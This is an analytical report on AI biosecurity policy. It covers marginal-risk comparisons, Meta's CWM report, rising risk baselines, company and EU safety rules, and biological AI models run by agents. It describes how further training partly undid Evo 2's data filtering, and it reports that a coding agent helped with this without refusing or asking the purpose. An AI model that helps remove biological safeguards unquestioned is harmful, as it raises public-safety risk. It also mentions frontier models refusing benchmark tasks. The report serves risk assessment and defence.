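Open models also have benefits, because researchers can study them and companies can run them on confidential data. If an attacker can download an equally good model elsewhere, withholding another gives up those benefits for little protection. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that considering marginal risk helps keep restrictions proportionate. European transport regulators similarly require that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

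Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework alone cannot settle a release decision, because it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of. Their biological evidence is also dated. The two early studies they cited found that language models gave no significant advantage over the internet, but the later computer-based trial with novices found a large one.

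### Meta's Code World Model

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses the comparative argument. It compares Code World Model (CWM), a programming model with 32 billion parameters, with three open-weight models: Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Meta concluded that CWM posed no "additional frontier risks beyond those present in the current AI ecosystem" and released the weights.

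All the tests were automated. In biology, Meta used public question sets, three of SecureBio's tests of practical knowledge, and two private sets written with outside experts. The private sets cover laboratory work with relatively low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones. One has 300 questions on practical knowledge, and the other has 400 based on 60 laboratory protocols. In chemistry, Meta used only the 408 chemistry questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Meta also tested hacking ability but reported no radiological or nuclear tests.

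| Test (% correct) | CWM | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | 23.8 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 40.7 | 22 |
| Human pathogens | 31.2 | 39.4 | 33.2 | 48.1 | 31 |
| Molecular biology | 32.7 | 41.8 | 38.5 | 47.4 | 33 |
| Finding errors in protocols (BioLP-Bench) | 17.7 | 15.9 | 12.5 | 25.0 | – |
| Meta's private protocol questions | 43.6 | 46.0 | 51.0 | 50.3 | – |
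| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, chemistry | 64.6 | 76.5 | 65.9 | 73.3 | – |

Meta concluded from the chemical and biological results that CWM "consistently performs at or below the level" of the other models. That is accurate if it means CWM never beat the best of the three, since gpt-oss outscored it on every test in the table. But it doesn't hold for each of the other two models, because CWM outscored both at finding errors in protocols. Its lead over Qwen3-Coder was larger than the margins of error.

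A new model should be compared with the best one already available, because an attacker can choose that one instead. By that standard, CWM probably gave attackers little new help with biology. The three comparison models also date from 2025. Stronger open-weight models existed by 11 May 2026, the date of Meta's report, and comparing CWM with those would have set an easier standard to meet.

The main weakness of Meta's comparison is that Meta did not retrain CWM to remove refusals or improve its harmful abilities. It assumed that an attacker would not be an expert in developing language models, and said it planned to study such retraining later. But anyone can retrain an open-weight model, and two models that score the same before retraining may not score the same afterwards. Meta's results therefore compare the models as released, and a skilled attacker may not use them in that form.

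The comparison also made a potentially worrying result look ordinary. CWM roughly matched human experts on three tests of practical biology, but all three comparison models had already reached that level, so its scores added nothing new. Matching the expert average was no longer a useful warning sign by then, but comparing CWM with other models would have made even a much better warning sign look ordinary if those models had shown it too.

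Meta's February 2025 rulebook makes release almost automatic when equally capable models already exist. Its definition of critical risk, quoted in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), requires that an attack "would not occur without this particular model". If two equally dangerous models are already public, an attacker could use either, so neither meets that definition.

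### How the baseline rises

The *International AI Safety Report* warns of a "boiling frog" problem, in which many small increases in risk add up to a large one. Suppose everyone agrees at the start that no open-weight model should score above 60 on a test of hazardous ability, and the best one available scores 40. Developers may release a new model if it scores no more than three points above the best open-weight model at the time, because they consider three points negligible.

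1. The first developer releases a model that scores 43, three points above the baseline of 40.
2. The second compares its model with the new baseline of 43 and releases it at 46.
3. The next four developers do the same, at 49, 52, 55 and 58.
4. The seventh compares its model with the one at 58 and releases it at 61.

Every developer followed the rule, but anyone can now download a model that all of them would have rejected at the start. If B is the original baseline, d is the permitted increase and T is the agreed limit, the limit fails at the first release n for which

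B + n × d > T

With one release every two months, the seventh would come after 14 months. If developers had kept comparing new models with the original score of 40, the second release would already have failed.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could make risk grow exponentially. This would happen if each release could add a fixed percentage to the risk. At 10% per release, the risk would more than double after eight releases.

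A strict version of Meta's "at or below" standard would keep the baseline from rising, because it would allow only models no better than the best existing one. CWM did not raise the baseline in biology, since gpt-oss was already stronger. But measurement error could still let the baseline creep up. The margins of error on Meta's virology scores were six to eight points, so a model that was really a few points better than its predecessor could easily pass as equal.

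The baseline also rises when a developer that follows no such rule releases a stronger model. In the example, one careless release at 70 would let every other developer release at 70 too. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, because the least responsible developer sets the standard for the rest.

The comparison is also unsound if nobody has fully tested the older models. OpenAI partly justified releasing gpt-oss by comparing it with existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls this approach a "moving target". According to Transformer, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks but did not present comparable evaluations. Meta later used gpt-oss as one of its three reference models. OpenAI had at least tested gpt-oss thoroughly, but Ho and Berg found no published biological risk tests from Alibaba, which made another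 of the three.

Meta ran its own tests on Alibaba's model, so it knew how that model compared with its own, but the comparison did not show whether their shared level of capability was safe. Transport regulators can use years of accident records to judge the safety of existing technology. Open-weight models have been available for a much shorter time, and a biological attack could take longer to prepare than some of these models have existed. The lack of an attack so far is therefore weak evidence that the current level of capability is acceptable.

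### Why an equally capable model can still add risk

Even an accurate comparison of capabilities can miss some of the added risk. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for misuse risk to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to a competitor's level:

- Attackers already know about the competitor's model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing by using the two models together.

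Suppose 100 people want help with a weapon, and only 20 of them know about a permissive open-weight model. The other 80 use a popular chatbot that refuses. If the chatbot's developer removes its safeguards because the permissive model already exists, all 100 people can get help instead of 20, although neither model has become more capable.

The first two conditions matter most for impulsive or inexperienced attackers. A careful attacker will look for the most useful model, and SecureBio's refusal test suggests that another permissive model would give them few extra answers. A new model could still help them by being more accurate.

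Size can also matter. CWM has about one-fifteenth as many parameters as Qwen3-Coder and can run on much smaller machines. If two models are equally useful to an attacker, the one that fits on an ordinary workstation is available to more people and harder to monitor.

Pointing to an equally capable closed model is an especially risky way to justify an open-weight release. The open-weight model adds risk even if it scores exactly the same, because nobody can withdraw published weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible. But it warns that a comparison at release does not show how much harm the model could do later, because users may remove its protections through further training.

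*marginal risk is bs*, a short polemic, calls the idea of marginal risk "yet another excuse to keep building dangerous AI systems" and compares AI companies to laboratories that do risky pathogen research with poor security. Williams and colleagues offer a legal analogy in which a worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would hold all five liable. The analogy is fair where several companies could each have prevented part of the danger, but it applies less well to a company that releases a weaker model after someone else has irreversibly published a stronger one.

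### Fixed limits and Anthropic's rules

The most direct protection against a rising baseline is a limit that stays the same when a competitor releases a new model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and recommends that they state their choice clearly. Comparing a new model with the technology of 2023 still measures marginal risk, but keeps each release from making the next one easier to justify.

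METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets a fixed limit for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the limit if it gives non-experts enough expert-level guidance to make them significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. Under the framework, a developer would not publish the weights of such a model. METR suggests treating a model as over the limit if it performs about as well on biological tests as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, the first models that their developers treated as possibly posing this danger.

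Today's best open-weight models would probably fail that test, since they appear to have caught up with the first two of those models. But METR allows that new evidence, such as a laboratory uplift study, could show that models at this level are less dangerous than developers feared. Such evidence would be a much better reason to raise a limit than a competitor's release, because it bears on how dangerous the models are.

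The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says that fixed baselines are clear and consistent but could handicap development if others proceed with weaker safeguards. Moving baselines avoid that problem but allow "risk creep". Partly because fixed baselines can put a developer at a disadvantage, at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred in some way to risk relative to competitors, according to Williams and colleagues. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI can do this only if it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces it and stays more protective than that competitor. Because the last condition depends on the competitor's safeguards,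 OpenAI's minimum safeguards could weaken if competitors became less careful.

Anthropic now treats this as a collective action problem. Its earlier policy aimed to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. In the policy in force since July 2026, Anthropic argues that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace of development and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic therefore no longer promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't.

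In exchange, the policy requires more openness when the company relies on comparison. Anthropic must acknowledge that a model poses significant absolute risk even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If it judges that the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its Risk Report must cover:

- how its models and protections compare with competitors';
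- how that comparison affected its risk assessment;
- the benefits of keeping its current models or developing stronger ones;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

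These rules make a rising baseline harder to hide but do not prevent it. Anthropic itself decides whether the absolute risk is high and whether marginal risk played a major role, and the policy sets no limit on the risk that the board and trust may approve. Anthropic makes a firmer promise that, if it has a clear lead, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But that promise applies only if a model can automate AI research, so it would not cover a model with exceptional skill only in biology.

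Developers of weaker models could combine the two approaches by setting a fixed limit for biological ability and using comparison only below it, with the strongest fully tested open-weight model as the reference. The decision is harder for a model above the limit when equally capable ones are already public, because withholding it might prevent little harm, but releasing it would still make dangerous help easier to find. Zhang also notes that developers often struggle to establish a shared baseline for such comparisons. Given that uncertainty and the fact that a release is permanent, the developer should have to show that releasing the model would not meaningfully increase access to dangerous help, not just that it scores no higher on benchmarks than public models.

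### The EU's exemption from security duties

European rules use the comparative argument for a narrower purpose. Commitment 6 of the safety chapter in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires developers to protect their models against theft and unauthorised access. A model is fully exempt from this commitment if its capabilities "are inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download.

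The reasoning is stronger for theft than for release. Someone who can freely download a better model has little reason to steal a worse one, so guarding the worse one prevents little harm. The exemption also applies only if the protected model is inferior, not merely equal in capability. Under Commitments 4 and 5, the developer must still decide whether the model's risks are acceptable and put suitable safeguards in place, which might include filters or staged access.

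However, Commitment 6 refers only to "capabilities", while the code's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models requires a separate comparison for each kind of risk. A closed model could be weaker than an open-weight one overall and still be better at virology. If its developer claimed the exemption based on its overall ranking, a thief could gain biological abilities that no downloadable model offers. Requiring the closed model to be weaker in each dangerous field would prevent this.

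The exemption also covers more models as open-weight ones improve. Open-weight models have already overtaken Claude Opus 4 in general ability, so the code would probably no longer require any security measures for a model like it. Anthropic still promises in its own policy to maintain or improve its protections against theft for models that could significantly help people make known chemical or biological weapons.

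## Does the limit hold for specialised biological models?

The limit does not hold for specialised biological models, because a small one can outperform every chatbot at a narrow task, such as predicting the shape of a protein, even if it is useless for anything else. Testing a frontier model together with these tools partly restores the limit, mainly for attackers who would need the frontier model to run the tools for them.

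### What biological AI models do

DNA is a string of chemical letters of four kinds, and a protein is a chain of amino acids of 20 kinds. A biological AI model learns patterns from large collections of these sequences. Some models predict a property of a sequence. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shape a protein will fold into. Others generate new sequences. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, learned to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word. It can generate new DNA sequences. It can also estimate whether a mutation is damaging, because damaging mutations tend to make a sequence less like those found in nature.

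Some of the generated sequences work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a working fluorescent protein, designed with the protein model ESM3, that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. Researchers also used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of these viruses were viable in the laboratory. Nobody has published a similar result for a new human pathogen. A dangerous pathogen would also need traits such as spreading easily and causing serious disease, and a model that can write a plausible genome may not help much with those.

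These abilities do not fit on the scale that developers use for chatbots. Evo 2 cannot explain to a novice why a cell culture died, and a chatbot that can may be poor at predicting the effect of a mutation. There is no single ranking of biological models either. Teran (2026) notes in *AIxBio Horizon Scan* that tools built for one purpose still beat large, general biological models on specific tasks. In one benchmark Teran cites, general DNA models did worse than specialised ones at predicting how active a gene would be. A chatbot's place at the top of a general ranking therefore sets no limit on what biological models can do.

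### Too small for the compute thresholds

Training compute is a poor guide to what a biological model can do. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* surveys 1,196 models released since September 2024. Where their training compute is known, it ranges from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ calculations. Epoch AI thinks progress depends more on good data than on computing power. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black give AlphaFold 2 as an example in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (2026). They estimate that training it cost about $1 million in 2021 and could cost as little as $50,000 now, but that collecting the protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion.

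President Biden's executive order on AI, from October 2023, made some allowance for this. It required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but lowered the figure to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, as Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* reported. The largest version of Evo 2 illustrates the difference. It has 40 billion parameters and learned from about nine trillion DNA letters. A common rule of thumb for training compute gives

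6 × parameters × letters = 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴

This is about 20 times the order's biological threshold, but only a fifth of the EU's general threshold and a fiftieth of California's.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). California and New York later passed laws that set no lower compute threshold for biological models. A DNA model may also fall outside those laws and the EU's rules if it does not count as general-purpose.

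Restoring the old threshold would help only a little, because many useful tools need far fewer than 10²³ calculations. Righetti and colleagues report that three graduate students at MIT took four months to build Boltz-1, which is about as accurate as AlphaFold 3. A rule based on what a tool does, such as predicting how a virus escapes immunity, would make more sense, but regulators would find it harder to check.

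### How many tools exist, and how many have safeguards

Surveys count the tools in different ways, but they all show that most are open in some form and very few have safeguards. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites the Global Risk Index, whose researchers found 1,107 tools from 76 countries. Almost as many came out in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The researchers assessed 57 of the most advanced tools in detail. Of these, 82.5% had at least one open component, and 61.5% of the tools they considered potentially dangerous were fully open. They found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely available it was, so developers apparently did not restrict the riskier tools more tightly.

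Epoch AI's survey gives lower figures for openness. Developers had published the weights of about 23% of the models and the code for running 58% of them. The figures differ partly because a tool with public code but private weights counts as partly open in the first survey. Epoch AI also covered many obscure models, most of them from universities, while the index assessed only advanced ones.

The best-known figure on safeguards comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which says that 3% of 375 surveyed tools have any. The figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI study, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), in which Villalobos and Atanasov reported that "fewer than 3%" of more than 360 models had safeguards such as filtered training data, refusals or access controls. They prioritised recent models that were especially capable, large or influential, so the sample was not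 random. They also noted that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards.

Epoch AI's newer survey found safeguards in a similar share of models, 3.2%, but it includes frontier chatbots, which account for more than half of the models with safeguards. Without them the share is 1.4%, or fewer than 20 models. The true number may be slightly higher, because Epoch AI used a language model to search most of the papers and then checked by hand every safeguard the model had found. That check would remove false positives but would not find safeguards the model had missed.

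Many of these tools have little to do with pathogens or toxins, so a missing safeguard is not always a problem. It is more worrying that only 2.5% of the surveyed models had a documented risk assessment before release, and most of those were frontier chatbots. Righetti and colleagues point out that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to test for biological dangers before release.

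Testing each original model would still leave about one in five of the surveyed models untested, because these are modified versions of existing ones. Developers built 58 of them on ESM-2, a family of protein models, and trained each further for its own task. A test of ESM-2 would therefore not set an upper limit on what all 58 can do.

### What BioRiskEval found about filtered data

The developers of Evo 2 took the unusual precaution of leaving viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested how well this worked. They built BioRiskEval, a set of three tests on viruses that infect humans, and ran it on a seven-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 before and after further training on the kind of data that had been left out.

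| Test | What it measures | Before further training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence modelling | How well the model predicts the genetic letters of a virus | Poor | As good as on harmless DNA for a closely related virus, much less improvement for a more distant one |
| Mutation effects | Correlation between the model's ranking of mutations and laboratory measurements | 0.034 | 0.164 |
| Virulence | Correlation between predicted and measured deadliness of influenza strains in mice | 0.46 | About 5% higher |

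The first test uses perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a sequence:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each correct next letter. Guessing evenly among the four letters of DNA gives a perplexity of 4, and perfect prediction gives 1. Wei and colleagues kept one species of virus out of the further training and found that the model soon predicted it as well as harmless DNA. When they held out a whole genus, a broader group, perplexity fell by about 20% in one virus family but stayed higher than on harmless DNA. In a second family it did not fall significantly. Filtering therefore gave some protection where an attacker had no data on a virus's close relatives, but very little where such data existed.

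Further training raised the model's score for ranking mutations almost fivefold, from a very low base to a correlation of 0.164. If both rankings follow bell curves, the model now puts two random mutations in the right order about 55% of the time, compared with 51% before and 50% by chance. It performed almost as well as an unfiltered version of ESM-2. Wei and colleagues call the correlation modest and do not think an attacker could readily exploit it.

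The virulence result suggests that filtering never removed some of the relevant information. Wei and colleagues took these predictions from the model's internal activity, where the signal was already present before any further training. They found the same for mutations, with a correlation of 0.159. Evo 2 also scored 53% higher on mutations and 77% higher on virulence than a chatbot model of similar size that had not been trained on DNA. But the 77% difference implies that the chatbot model reached about 0.26 on virulence, so part of Evo 2's score probably comes from simple patterns in the sequences.

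BioRiskEval covers only one biological model, and its virulence data cover only influenza. Strict filtering has been more robust in language models, perhaps because a model learns less about weapons from text about harmless biology than it learns about a virus from related sequences.

### Why these tools may matter mostly to experts

Righetti and colleagues recount that biosecurity researchers originally divided the risk from AI into two kinds. Chatbots would "raise the floor" by making knowledge available to novices, and biological models would "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design more dangerous pathogens. On this view, a novice gains almost nothing from a biological model. The user has to choose the right tool, prepare its input, often write some code, and understand an output that may be a list of numbers.

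Even a correct output is only a design, and many designs do not work, so a team has to make and test the promising ones in a laboratory. Teran reports that biological models are still poor at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses, and do badly on cases unlike their training data. An expert could therefore spend months testing a model's suggestions and find nothing useful.

Because the tools require training and a laboratory, a novice alone with a protein model is not much of a worry. A skilled team is much more of one, since it already has both. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that such a team may gain less in relative terms, because it starts from a high level, but that even a small improvement could matter more in its hands. The companies' higher thresholds concern this kind of attacker. A company could correctly find that its chatbot cannot replace a world-class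 specialist, even if a biological model does part of that specialist's work.

Chemistry has a similar problem. The same review describes how researchers, as a warning, redirected a drug-discovery model towards toxicity. Within hours it generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, including known agents and new ones. Making a chemical weapon would take much more than these computer designs, but a general test of chatbots would not have revealed the model's ability to produce them.

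### Agents that run the tools

Frontier models can now act as agents that plan a task, run software and use the results to decide what to do next. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) argued that agents make the old division between frontier models and specialised biological tools less useful. Agents can lower barriers for novices by choosing a tool, running it and explaining the output, and they can help experts by coordinating several tools and searching through many more designs. The brief also warns that an agent might rebuild a restricted tool from published papers or get round the protections in an existing one.

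The Forum recommends testing agents and tools together because the combination may have abilities that are "not readily apparent when either is evaluated in isolation". The brief relies on expert opinion and other groups' research and reports no experiments of its own, so it identifies possible dangers but doesn't show how large they are.

Direct tests suggest that agents can already use the tools, though not reliably. In a study from the research organisation RAND, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading models. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function. Scores fell to roughly 30–70% when the question described a research project and the model had to work out what kind of tool it needed.

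Lee and colleagues then had the agents operate two tools, one that predicts how viruses escape immunity and one that designs proteins. Most agents could do the basic tasks, but not every time, and a single data-handling error often ruined an otherwise sensible attempt. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help, and on one task their results got worse.

These results could understate the danger, because a person watching the agent might correct such a slip in a minute. But the researchers had already downloaded the tools and installed the supporting software, which saved the agents some difficult work. They did not test in a laboratory whether any of the designed proteins worked, or measure how well people would have done without an agent.

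The study also could not fully measure what the leading closed models could do with the tools, because they often refused tasks that involved viruses. On a harmless task with a fluorescent protein, the best open-weight models were about as reliable as the closed ones. Lee and colleagues warn that this task was too simple to reveal a difference in design ability. Still, an attacker who wanted an agent for basic work with these tools would not necessarily need a frontier model.

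Other tests also found both skill and failure. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, a 2025 benchmark on protein design, three of six frontier models refused every task and the others were inconsistent, especially at planning. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared agents with PhD biologists who had some coding experience. The agents matched or beat the biologists on well-documented procedures but had mixed results on work that needed biological creativity.

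Developers are already selling such combinations. OpenAI offers its life-sciences model with an add-on that connects to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, according to Teran. Testing the model alone would miss part of what customers can do with it, although OpenAI vets them. Anthropic's test on harmless virus shells lets a chatbot use a specialised protein model, which is closer to how a capable user would work.

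AI agents can also modify biological tools. Righetti and colleagues report that one of them, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Anthropic's coding agent to partly undo Evo 2's data filtering in a weekend. The agent never refused or asked about the purpose. Evo 2's perplexity fell from 3.61 to 2.44 on the viruses in the new training data, but only from 3.60 to 3.09 on other viruses, a change that was not statistically significant. The researchers consider the present risk low because other public models are already better at some of the tasks that matter for misuse. An AI engineer is not a typical novice either. But the researchers found that companies mostly test whether a chatbot can operate biological tools, and apparently not whether it can dangerously modify them or build new ones.

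### Does testing the two together restore the limit?

A combined test sets a limit only for the tools it includes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the frontier model Large runs a biological tool correctly 80% of the time, the weaker model Small 50% of the time, and the tool produces a workable design in 10% of correct runs. Large then succeeds 8% of the time and Small 5%, so testing Large with this tool also sets a limit for Small using the same tool.

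Then a university publishes a better tool that produces a workable design three times in ten. Small now succeeds 15% of the time, almost double the limit set by the earlier test of Large, though neither chatbot has changed. If the testers repeat the test with the new tool, Large succeeds 24% of the time, so the limit is above Small's rate again. An expert who can run the tool without a chatbot can still exceed that limit. If the expert runs the tool correctly 95% of the time, they succeed 28.5% of the time.

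A combined test can therefore restore most of the limit for novices who want to make a known biological weapon. They depend on the agent to choose and run the tool, so what the best agent can do with the best available tools is a reasonable guide to the most they could achieve. The testers would have to switch off the model's refusals, let a person correct simple mistakes, allow the agent to modify the tools, and repeat the test when an important new tool appears. Most companies' rules tie full testing to changes in their own models, so a new tool from a university might not prompt a test, although Anthropic could cover it in its regular Risk Reports.

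The combined test is useful, but it does not restore the limit for skilled teams trying to make a novel biological weapon. These teams can run the tools themselves, train them on private data and check the results in their own laboratories. Evaluators therefore need to test the most worrying biological models directly, with experts as the users. The same reasoning probably applies to chemical weapons and drug-design models, though there is less evidence. Biological tools do not affect the limit for radiological and nuclear weapons.

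Evaluators can test biological models directly without testing all of them. The Global Risk Index narrowed 1,107 tools to 57 for close assessment and classed only some of those as potentially dangerous. Frontier developers and government institutes have the AI agents and experience to test a list of that size, which most of the universities that build the tools lack.
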